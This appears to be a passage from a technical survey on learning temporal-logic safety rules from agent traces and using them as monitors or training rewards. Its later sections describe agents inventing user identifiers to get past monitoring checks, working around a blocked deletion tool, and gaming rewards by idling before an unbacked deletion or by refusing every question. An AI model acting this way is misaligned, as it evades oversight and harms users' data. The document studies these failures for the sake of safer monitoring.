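Camacho and McIlraith use their SAT learner with a different kind of question, the equivalence query. Their program finds a smallest formula that fits the examples so far and asks the teacher whether it means exactly the same as the target. If it doesn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a trace that the formula misclassifies. The program adds this trace to the examples and repeats the process until the teacher confirms the formula.

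In the experiments, the teacher was a program that knew the target. Given a guess, it built automata for "target but not guess" and "guess but not target" and searched them for a trace that separated the two formulas. Learning each of six small targets, such as p U q, took between 5 and 11 examples. A characteristic sample, which would identify the corresponding automaton without a teacher, has between 22 and 42 examples.

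This scheme needs no limit on the size of the rule, because the teacher rejects a wrong formula and the search moves on to larger ones. But a human teacher would have to judge a formula on all traces at once, and Siu et al. and Greenman et al. found that people often misjudge formulas.

Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, ask only for labels. The user describes a robot task in English and demonstrates it once. A solver proposes a few small formulas that fit the demonstration, preferring those whose propositions and operators match words in the description. The program shows the user short runs that separate the two best-ranked candidates. For "take one red item from (7,4)", it shows the robot picking up a green item there. When the user rejects this run, the program discards the candidate "pick up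 one item of any colour".

The experiment covered ten tasks, run five times each, with five initial candidates of size four or less. The program found the right formula in 38 of the 50 runs, after an average of 2.4 questions. Before any questions, the top-ranked candidate was right in 15 runs. When the program ignored the English description, it succeeded in 9 runs.

The questions can only distinguish between candidates that the solver proposed, and in the other 12 runs the right formula wasn't among them. For the task "get one item from (1,2) and one from (3,1)", even a larger size limit didn't help. The program returned a formula that also required getting the items in that order. This formula fitted the demonstration and was shorter than the right one.

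The method also assumes that a user never demonstrates more than necessary, so it labels every shorter beginning of the demonstration as unacceptable. Dropping this assumption reduced the successes from 38 to 16. The assumption suits tasks that the robot has to complete, the only kind Gavran and colleagues consider, but it fails for safety rules. If someone demonstrates {b}{d}, the method would label {b} as unacceptable, although an agent that makes a backup and stops obeys the backup rule.

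### Thirty-six targets and a simulated teacher

Roy and Huang tested their loop on 36 target formulas. Twenty had "free" traces, in which any of three propositions could be true at any step. The other 16 came from four simulated environments: an office, a taxi, and two small grids in which an agent needs a key to open a locked door. For these 16, the program queried only traces that the environment allows. A simulated teacher labelled ten random initial traces and then answered every query correctly. With five random seeds per target, each version of the learner had 100 runs on free traces and 80 in the environments.

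They compared two versions of the stopping rule. The exhaustive version compares the hypothesis with every rival. The shorter version compares it with the three highest-ranked rivals and stops if none of them leads to a question. In the table, the first two columns of results show how often the shorter version found a formula equivalent to the target, and the last two show how many labels the exhaustive version used, including the initial labels.

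| Order of rivals | Three rivals, free traces | Three rivals, environments | All rivals, free traces | All rivals, environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 92 of 100 | 40 of 80 | 16.2 labels | 12.5 labels |
| Most similar behaviour first | 64 of 100 | 40 of 80 | 15.9 labels | 12.2 labels |
| Least similar behaviour first | 100 of 100 | 41 of 80 | 16.1 labels | 12.5 labels |
| Most even split of the version space first | 100 of 100 | 64 of 80 | 15.7 labels | 12.4 labels |

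The exhaustive version identified the target in every run, as the theory predicts. In smallest-first order, it needed 6.2 labels beyond the initial ten on free traces and 2.5 in environments. The 2.5 probably understates the number of questions, because it was calculated by subtracting ten from the total number of labels. Some environment runs used only five labels in total, presumably because identical initial rollouts were counted once.

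The shorter version failed when all three of its rivals were equivalent to the hypothesis. Equivalent rivals produce no question, so the program stopped while formulas with other meanings were still in the version space. This is more likely when the most similar rivals come first, and even more likely in environments, where the exhaustive version discarded around 300 equivalent rivals per run, compared with 12 to 20 on free traces.

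The number of labels grew slowly with the size of the target, which Roy and Huang measure in syntax-tree nodes, counting ¬p as one node. On free traces, the average rose from 10.6 labels at size 2 to 20.9 at size 7. At size 7 the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas, and reducing that many to one would take 23 labels if every label halved the version space.

Computation is the tighter limit. Roy and Huang also represented the version space with a SAT encoding instead of listing the formulas. For targets of size 7, the SAT version took 22.4 seconds per run, compared with 8.8 for enumeration, but used 486 MB of memory instead of 702 MB. When they allowed formulas of up to nine nodes, enumeration needed about 70 seconds and 3.5 GB. SAT stayed below 0.6 GB, but only two of eight runs finished within ten minutes. In all eight, the program found a correct hypothesis, then spent the remaining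 time blocking other numberings of equivalent formulas, one at a time.

### Hints in plain language

A negative label marks a run as unacceptable without giving the reason, so Roy and Huang also let the learner query the teacher for it. First-level queries cover the type of problem, for example whether something required is missing or events happen in the wrong order. At the second level, the teacher states a requirement, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", which becomes the formula G(pickup → F deliver). The requirement may be only part of the rule. In their delivery-robot example, this hint reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16.

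The learner can use a hint to rank the rival formulas, which changes only their order, or to prune the search. When pruning, it first searches the formulas that match the hint and tries others only if none of those fits the labels. The table shows the results for the exhaustive version.

| Hint | Free traces | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 100, 16.2 labels | 80 of 80, 12.5 labels |
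| Correct type, pruning | 100 of 100, 14.6 labels | 80 of 80, 10.5 labels |
| Wrong type, ranking | 100 of 100, 15.7 labels | 80 of 80, 12.6 labels |
| Wrong type, pruning | 74 of 100 | 43 of 80 |
| Wrong requirement, pruning | 58 of 100 | not reported |

Correct hints saved at most 16% of the labels, while pruning with wrong hints cut the success rate to between 54% and 74%. Not all of these failures are serious. In one, the learner returned F G a instead of G F a, which differ over finite traces only on the empty trace. But a user cannot tell harmless failures from harmful ones, and saving two labels is a small benefit for that risk.

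An honest answer can still mislead the learner. Someone who sees a deletion before a backup would naturally say that the events happened in the wrong order. Roy and Huang's patterns for that answer include B U B′ and G(B → F B′), but none of them can express the backup rule, which is also true when neither event happens. If a formula of one of these shapes fits the labels, a pruning learner never reaches the backup rule.

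### What random tests miss

After the loop ends, the program can test its final formula on fresh random traces. The argument behind the earlier sample bound, applied to this one formula, shows that a formula that passes P independent tests has, with confidence 1 − δ, an error of at most

ln(1/δ) / P.

With δ = 0.05, passing 60 tests limits the error to 5%, and passing 300 limits it to 1%. Unlike the guarantee for the loop, this one holds even if the class doesn't contain the intended rule.

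Roy and Huang applied the test to every formula that the shorter version of their learner returned. On free traces, random tests exposed 38 of the 44 wrong formulas within 30 traces and all 44 within 60. In the environments, random rollouts exposed only 3 of the 135 wrong formulas within 60 tests and 21 within 300. Those 21 included all 15 for the locked-door grids, but only 6 of the 105 for the office and none of the 15 for the taxi.

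The test's guarantee held, because the undetected formulas had an error of at most 0.2%, estimated from 20,000 rollouts each. A formula with an error of 0.2% passes 300 tests more than half the time, and it takes about 1,500 tests to have a 95% chance of exposing it. The formulas were almost always right about random behaviour but wrong about some runs that the environment allows.

A low error under random actions is weak evidence of a low error on a competent agent's runs. The rollouts averaged about ten random actions, and a taxi that moves at random for ten steps hardly ever delivers its passenger. Two formulas that differ only after a delivery would therefore give the same result in almost every test. A trained taxi agent delivers a passenger in almost every run, so the 0.2% error could grow to cover most of the runs that a monitor checks.

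Searching directly for disagreements took far fewer labels than random testing, where 300 tests missed 114 of the 135 wrong formulas. The exhaustive version of the search, which compares all the rivals, identified every target in the environments and needed on average 1.8 to 3.8 more labels than the shorter version.

### Equivalence relative to an environment

When the program asks only about possible runs, it cannot separate formulas that differ only on impossible ones. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent relative to an environment E if they agree on every run that E allows:

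L(E) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅,

where L(E) is the set of possible runs and L(φ) △ L(ψ) is the set of traces that satisfy exactly one of the formulas. To check this, the progression search also keeps track of the environment's state and follows only the steps possible from there. The check requires a complete model of the environment. If a program merely samples runs and finds no disagreement, the formulas may still differ.

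All 80 successes in the environments are successes in this weaker sense. One target in the locked-door grid is ¬o U k, "do not open the door until you have the key", where o means that the door is open and k that the agent carries the key. No agent can open the door without the key, so this target agrees with F k, "get the key at some point", on every possible run. F k is the smaller formula, and asking for labels on possible runs cannot rule it out. In a building with an unlocked door, an agent that opens the door first and fetches the key later satisfies F k but breaks the intended rule.

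The layout of a map can have the same effect. Danas, Nelson and colleagues, in *Formal Dialogue Model for Language Grounding Error Recovery*, consider the command "avoid room 1 until you go to landmark 1". A faulty translation swaps the room and the landmark, giving ¬landmark1 U room1. On their map, the landmark is inside the room, so every run that satisfies the correct formula also satisfies the faulty one. Only a run in which the robot enters the room away from the landmark can separate them. If the landmark were outside the room, a robot that visited the landmark first would obey the command and violate the faulty formula.

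Asking about free traces avoids this problem, because the resulting rule doesn't depend on what the current environment prevents. But the labeller must then judge runs that can't currently happen, such as opening a locked door without a key, and may have to answer more questions. A compromise would be to model the versions of the environment that developers expect, such as one where the deletion tool has no built-in check, and ask about runs that are possible in any of them.

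### A known size limit and a perfect teacher

Roy and Huang set the maximum formula size to one more than the size of the target. A real user doesn't know the target's size, and would get no warning if the limit were too low. With a limit of four distinct subformulas, the version space for the four-trace sample contains only F d → b and its other numberings, so the loop would find no rival with a different meaning, request no labels and return the wrong rule. Random tests help because they don't depend on the limit. F d → b misclassifies about 16% of ten-step traces when the agent's actions are random, so 60 tests would almost certainly reveal the error. Rollouts from an agent that always begins with a backup would never reveal it.

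The experiments used only a simulated teacher, which made no mistakes. A single wrong label can permanently remove the intended rule from the candidates. If a person labels traces with 95% accuracy and errors are independent, the chance that 16 labels are all correct is about 44%. At 90% accuracy, the chance is below 19%.

Two other studies give some idea of how accurate people are. Danas and colleagues had 100 crowd workers each make 38 judgments about whether a robot's path satisfied an English command. Just over a third scored below 68%, which Danas and colleagues attribute to workers not taking the task seriously. Nearly all the others scored between 75% and 100%.

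Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, tested a whole loop with people. Their tool, PICK, normally gets a few candidate formulas from a language model and shows the user traces that separate them. For the LTL study, they instead took the candidates from formulas written in two earlier studies by people trained in LTL. Fifty crowd workers, who didn't need to know LTL, labelled traces of coloured lights for three English descriptions.

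The crowd workers ended with the correct formula in 84 of 150 cases, or 56%. The trained people, who wrote formulas for the same descriptions, were right 43% and 44% of the time. The comparison favours the crowd workers, because their candidates always included a correct formula. When they missed it, they had most likely mislabelled traces or misread the description.

PICK allows for such mistakes by discarding a candidate only after two labels count against it. In early trials with another formal language, one contrary label was enough to discard a candidate, and many participants eliminated every candidate. Tolerating mistakes requires more labels. Participants who reached the correct LTL formula needed a median of 8 to 16 labels to choose among three to nine candidates, about as many as Roy and Huang's perfect teacher needed to choose among thousands or millions of candidates.

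With so few candidates, a labelling mistake often rules out all of them, which Prasad and colleagues consider useful because it tells the user that something is wrong. This seldom happens when the version space starts with every small formula. Suppose the labeller for the backup rule accepts {d}{b}∅^ω by mistake. Among the formulas of size five or less, F d → F b and F d → (F d U b) still fit all the labels. If the labeller then labels {d}∅{b}∅^ω correctly, only the second formula remains. The program returns it as the identified rule, although a monitor that enforced it would never raise an alarm.

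## Rules learned from AI agents' traces

Researchers have begun to learn rules from the recorded runs of AI agents. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) does so for simple grid games, *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) for language-model agents that run code or control household robots, and *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) for agents in Minecraft and simulated homes. All three work from finite traces, and none uses a SAT solver to find an LTL formula that fits labelled runs. Roy and Huang ran a SAT-based learner on rollouts in simulated environments, but the actions were random and a program supplied the labels. Gaglione, Roy and colleagues learned their drone formulas from runs of trained policies, but used no negative traces. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, still lists mining specifications from labelled traces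 as future work.

### Mining rules for a frozen lake

In the frozen-lake game, a player crosses a grid to reach a goal without stepping into any of three holes. Each recorded run lists the coordinates of the player, the goal and the holes at every step. Kouteili and colleagues' program has to infer how the player can move from these runs. It first searches for functions that explain how each coordinate changes, and finds "add one" and "subtract one". It then treats these updates, and comparisons such as "the player is where the goal is", as propositions. The resulting logic, TSL_f, extends LTLf with updates and comparisons of data.

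The set-cover tool Bolt often returned only "eventually reach the goal", the smallest formula that separated wins from losses. This formula doesn't mention the holes, so it cannot help a player avoid them. An adapted version of Bolt therefore returns two formulas, each of which must fit all the labels. One has the form F ψ, and the other has the form G φ, where φ contains no temporal operator except X.

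The program recovered the goal, F(player = goal), and the safety rule "never move up" from two winning runs and two that ended in a hole. The safety rule fitted the labels because both losing runs included an upward move and neither winning run did. A synthesis tool then turned the two formulas into a controller, which chooses moves to satisfy them. The controller went straight down and fell into a hole.

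This fall became a third losing run. It ruled out "never move up", since the player had lost without moving up, and the program now returned

G ¬(player = h0 ∨ player = h1),

where h0 and h1 are two of the holes. The formula leaves out the third hole, h2, which no run had visited. No label depended on h2, and mentioning it would have made the formula larger. The next controller avoided h0 and h1 and fell into h2. After that run joined the sample, the safety rule covered all three holes, and the controller won consistently.

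Each fall served as a counterexample, as in Camacho and McIlraith's scheme, except that it came from the game instead of a teacher. Falls in a simulator do no harm, but an agent that learned the backup rule this way would have to lose real files to correct each mistake.

For the main experiments, Kouteili and colleagues used fixed samples of n winning and n losing runs. The table shows how many of 50 test games the controllers won.

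| Training boards | Test boards | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one board | new positions of holes and goal | 24 | 42 | 50 |
| varied positions | new positions | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| one board | new positions and sizes | 24 | 50 | 50 |
| varied positions and sizes | new positions and sizes | 42 | 50 | 50 |

Three programs that learn by imitating winning runs did worse. They won 64% to 84% of the games after 1,000 runs on varied boards, and 8% to 46% after 1,000 runs on a single board. The mined rules carry over to new boards because they compare the player's position with that of each hole. But the trace format helps a great deal, because its designer had already marked the holes as relevant by giving each one a variable. When the researchers encoded the same coordinates as separate bits for an LTLf learner, it returned formulas such as "bit 1 of x is eventually true", which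 fitted the labels but were useless as rules.

In another game, extra runs on the same board made no difference. The player has to walk around a cliff to a goal in the same row as the start. On the training board the cliff was one row high, and the mined rule kept the player out of the goal's row except in the first and last columns. This excludes exactly the cliff on that board, so no number of runs there could have separated "in the goal's row" from "below the top of the cliff". Where the cliff is two or three rows high, the rule lets the player walk into its upper rows. The controller won 17 of 50 games on varied boards for every n from 4 to 20, probably because about a third of the test boards had a cliff of height one. With training runs from varied boards, it won all 50 games from n = 4 on.

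### Editing expert rules for language-model agents

Ma and colleagues start from safety rules written by experts and edit them to fit labelled runs. A rule is a condition on a single event, such as "the code deletes a file, and the file is not temporary". A run counts as unsafe if any rule is true of any of its events. The conditions are built from ready-made predicates, 16 to 24 for each kind of agent.

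Their program, AutoSpec, repeats four steps:

1. Apply the current rules to the labelled runs, and collect the unsafe runs they miss and the safe runs they flag.
2. Search for a smallest combination of predicates that covers the missed runs but not the wrongly flagged ones. This step uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from positive and negative examples.
3. Turn the result into possible edits, which can add a condition or an exception, add a new rule, or drop a condition.
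4. Test the edited rules on all the labelled runs and keep the best version if it improves on the current one.

For example, a rule that flags every network call also flags harmless scripts that fetch software packages. The program finds that a predicate for package managers separates these scripts from the unsafe ones, so it adds an exception. Like the SAT search, it favors small combinations. But it edits the rules step by step and stops when no edit improves them, so the final rules may misclassify some runs, and smaller or better ones may exist.

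The data consisted of 191 code-execution runs, 91 of them unsafe, and 100 household-robot runs, 52 of them unsafe. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe runs that the method flags.

| Method | Code: precision | Code: recall | Household: precision | Household: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules, unedited | 0.544 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.327 |
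| Language model shown five runs of each class | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.842 | 0.923 |
| AutoSpec without logic programming | 1.000 | 0.316 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Random edits | 0.536 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.327 |
| AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.942 |

Ma and colleagues describe these as results on held-out runs, but that cannot be right for the household robots. The expert rules missed 35 unsafe runs and had a recall of 0.327, which implies that the test included 52 unsafe runs, as many as in the whole data set. A separate experiment, in which the program learned from a random 70% of the runs and was tested on the other 30%, gives a more reliable estimate. On the code runs, the learned rules had a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.917, so they missed about one unsafe run in twelve. On the household runs, they had a precision of 0.800 and a recall of 0.889, so they missed about one in nine.

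Even these figures may be optimistic. A language model wrote the safe code runs and was told to avoid triggering the security predicates, so those predicates can more easily separate them from unsafe runs. A random split is also a weak test of how the rules handle new kinds of danger, because both parts come from the same sources.

Ten practitioners rated the edited rules 4.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding and the language model's explanations 3.45. But they saw the correct label next to each decision, so they didn't have to spot faulty rules, which people found hard in the capture-the-flag experiment.

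### What short traces can show about order

The code runs average 1.4 events. Every run has at least one event, so more than half have exactly one. On a one-step trace, F φ and G φ both mean φ, φ U ψ means ψ, and X φ is false, so the temporal operators of LTLf are redundant. The backup rule and "never delete" both accept ∅ and {b} and reject {d}. Only a longer trace, such as {b}{d}, can distinguish them. Most of these runs would therefore have given a learner of temporal formulas no information about order.

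The household runs average 5.1 events, so order could matter, but a condition on single events cannot express it. Ma and colleagues motivate their work with a case where order does matter. Reading credentials and calling an outside service are each harmless, but doing the first and then the second may be theft. In their worked example, the program learns the condition "reads credentials and contacts an external host" from a run in which the two happen at different steps. By their definition, a rule with this condition applies only if both are true of the same event, so it would miss that run. If the rule could combine events, it would also flag a run that contacted the host before reading the credentials.

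They leave LTL to future work and point out that a predicate can depend on earlier events. With the predicate "a backup already exists", the backup rule becomes a condition on single events, which flags any deletion made when no backup exists. This would work, but whoever wrote the predicate must already have suspected that the order of backups and deletions matters.

A learner with temporal operators can infer the order of events without being given it. In a taxi game, Kouteili and colleagues recovered the goal "reach the passenger, and after that reach the destination" from 12 winning and 12 losing runs.

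### Rules from language models, instructions and correct runs

Gokhale and colleagues use one model to choose the agent's actions and a language model, the critic, to write rules from finished runs. The rules are LTL constraints of the form G(φ → X ψ), where φ describes the current state and ψ permits or forbids an action. For example, one rule forbids an agent that has a wooden pickaxe from making another. A verifier then rejects actions that break the rules. The runs are unlabelled, and the critic works from error messages, actions it identifies as wasteful, and states in which the existing rules permitted no action.

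The paper assigns safety rules, such as avoiding collisions, to human experts and efficiency rules to the critic, but apart from a hand-made filter in one Minecraft baseline, the experiments used only rules from the critic. With these rules, agents completed 72 of 100 household tasks, up from 47. In Minecraft, the average number of actions that the better of two existing agents needed to obtain a diamond fell from 45.5 to 35.8, and its share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%. The Minecraft experiment measured safety by counting failed or illegal actions. This is weak evidence about rules such as the backup rule, because a file system carries out a deletion whether or not there is a backup.

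*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and then uses language models to judge whether a run follows them. It uses neither labelled traces nor temporal logic, though some of the rules concern the order of actions. In one run, an airline agent correctly cancelled a customer's two duplicate bookings. The benchmark gave the run full marks, but AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100, partly because the agent had not fetched the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. That requirement came from a plan the language model had predicted for the task, so a tool of this kind can also penalise an agent for skipping steps that its developers never asked for.

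Elkoussy and Perez derive the rules for their benchmark from correct runs. A program carries out each procedure and records the calls. The recorded run determines constraints, written in first-order LTL over finite traces, on which tools the agent calls, how often, with what arguments and in what order. For real deployments, Elkoussy and Perez expect experts in the field to write the rules.

A single correct run cannot show which parts of its order matter. In Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark, the order of calls is part of the task by definition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the models they tested, gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls. They attribute results like this to shortcuts, such as making several calls at once instead of one after another. In a real workflow, the same figures could equally mean that the constraints were too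 strict.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* uses a solver only to enforce rules that developers write, such as "authenticate the user before opening an order". An SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to data such as numbers and text, checks each call that the agent proposes.

### A wrong rule as a monitor

Suppose a learner returns F d → b, "if you ever delete, begin with a backup", and developers use it to block tool calls. An agent waits one step, makes a backup and then tries to delete a folder. The monitor blocks the deletion because the backup wasn't the first step, and the task remains unfinished. Someone investigates and finds that the deletion should have been allowed. Labelling the run, with the deletion included, as acceptable rules out the formula.

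If the learner instead returns (d ∨ X d) → b, which requires an agent that deletes in the first two steps to begin with a backup, nobody gets such a warning. An agent can idle for two steps and then delete the folder without a backup. By then the monitor's verdict is permanently "true", so the log records the run as obeying the rule, and the mistake goes unnoticed until someone finds the folder missing.

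The expert rules that Ma and colleagues started from made both kinds of error. The code rules missed one unsafe run and flagged 31 safe ones, which users would soon have noticed. The household rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs, which nobody would have discovered by checking only the alarms.

The way people collect labels can make this worse. Ma and colleagues expect many labels to come from users who approve or reject individual actions. If users label only the actions a monitor has stopped, the only mistakes they can find are false alarms, so every correction loosens the rules. Finding missed violations requires labels on runs the monitor let through. If one in 1,000 of those runs contains a violation, a reviewer has to check about 3,000 of them, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding a violation.

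Gokhale and colleagues' system corrects only for rules that are too restrictive. It removes a rule once the agent has tried to break it more than a set number of times. This is sensible for rules about efficiency, but it would let an agent get rid of the backup rule by repeatedly trying to delete things.

People notice an overly strict rule sooner, but it can still do damage. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. One reason was that the agents invented user identifiers to get past the checks. The survey rates the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from one study in one domain. Still, an agent blocked from using the deletion tool by a faulty rule might also look for a workaround, such as overwriting the folder with a tool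 that d does not cover.

The effect of enforcing a rule also depends on the response to a violation. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked a call with a warning but let the agent insist on it, compliance rose for five of seven models. When they ended the run after repeated violations, three of the seven complied less than they did with either warnings or no enforcement. They also warn that stopping an agent halfway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state, even when the rule is right.

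### A wrong rule as a training signal

When developers reward an agent for satisfying a rule, they may stop noticing that the rule is too strict. An agent trained on F d → b can learn to begin every run with a backup, or never to delete anything. Either way it stops breaking the rule, so no blocked action reveals that the rule forbids acceptable behaviour. Similarly, on the frozen lake, "never move up" ruled out harmless moves, but the controller obeyed it, so none of its runs showed that moving up was safe. The rule failed only because it also allowed the player to walk into a hole.

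A permissive rule can be more dangerous as a training reward than as a monitor. If making a backup takes effort, an agent rewarded for satisfying (d ∨ X d) → b may learn to idle for two steps and then delete without a backup. A gap that the agent would previously have hit by accident then becomes part of its normal behaviour. In the frozen-lake game, a fall ended the game and gave the learner a new negative trace, but a deletion without a backup gives it no negative trace unless someone checks for it.

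Elkoussy and Perez show that such a reward can greatly change behaviour. They trained a small language model with a reward based half on compliance, a quarter on correct answers and a quarter on similarity to a correct run. On the full benchmark, average compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and the share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. The rules were correct by construction, and they did not test how errors in the rules would affect the trained model.

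Another of their rules requires every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in the output of some tool, so that the agent doesn't answer from memory. A refusal contains none of these, so it satisfies the rule. When they instructed the model Gemma-4-31B to answer only from retrieved evidence or else refuse, the share of runs that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Only 3.4% of runs were both correct and supported by evidence, and most of the other gains were refusals. An agent trained only on this rule could earn the full reward by refusing every question.
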